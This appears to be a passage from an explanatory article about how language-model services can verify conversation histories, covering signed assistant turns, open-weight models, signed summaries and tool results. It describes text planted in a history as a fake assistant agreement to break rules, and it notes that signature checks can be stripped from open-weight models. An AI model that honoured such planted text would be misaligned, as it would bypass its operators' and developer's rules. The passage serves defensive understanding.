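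Anthropic's closest guidance covers text in a user's message that is supposedly from the operator or Anthropic. Without verification, Claude should be wary of giving that text more trust than it gives the user. It can be less wary if the text is a request for more caution, because Claude would accept that request from a user anyway. The same reasoning could extend to assistant turns, though Anthropic doesn't spell this out and other extensions are possible. If an operator controls the history, Claude could trust an unverified reply as much as it trusts the operator. That would be enough trust to follow worked examples, but not to honor a planted agreement to break Anthropic's rules.

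### Open models and edited histories

Verification by a service can't protect an open-weight model that people run themselves, because whoever runs the model also runs the software that would check the signatures and can turn the check off. Microsoft considers the problem difficult to solve completely unless developers redesign the model's input to accept signatures. Even then, someone with the weights could probably train the model to ignore the signatures. Training a model to resist inserted text at least changes the weights, so every copy has the effect, though further training could weaken it too.

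A service that controls the history still has to allow honest edits. Developers summarize long conversations to save space, and they remove passwords, personal data or text that an attacker has slipped in. Under preserved thinking, Anthropic tells developers who remove such material to also remove every thinking block after the material first appears, so Claude has to continue without that reasoning.

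For summaries, Anthropic offers an alternative that keeps the check intact. Its service writes the summary and returns it in a signed block, which the client then sends in place of the old messages. The signature can show that the summary came from Anthropic's service, but the summary might still contain errors, such as changing the penguin to a giraffe. Storing the full conversation with the provider doesn't avoid this problem either, because the model may not be able to read all of it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

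A service that rejected every unsigned assistant message would also block worked examples and turns from other companies' models. It could instead accept these messages and label them for the model as written by someone else. Telling models who wrote a message removed a bias in Kumaran and colleagues' test but made little difference in Khullar and colleagues'. Neither study used labels that a service had verified. Such labels might make models less willing to follow useful examples.

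### Genuine replies that are wrong

A wrong running total would still pass a signature check if the model had written it. Verification might even give people misplaced confidence in a model's review of its own code, because the bias in such reviews was strongest when the model had actually written the code.

The same is true of tool results. In Pakhomov and colleagues' grid tasks, signing the receipts would have proved their origin but would not have corrected the wrong values in the grid.

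Catching these errors requires checking the content, for example by running tests on the code or inspecting the grid. Serval's reminders of the true count helped in a similar way, whether or not someone had planted the mistake.
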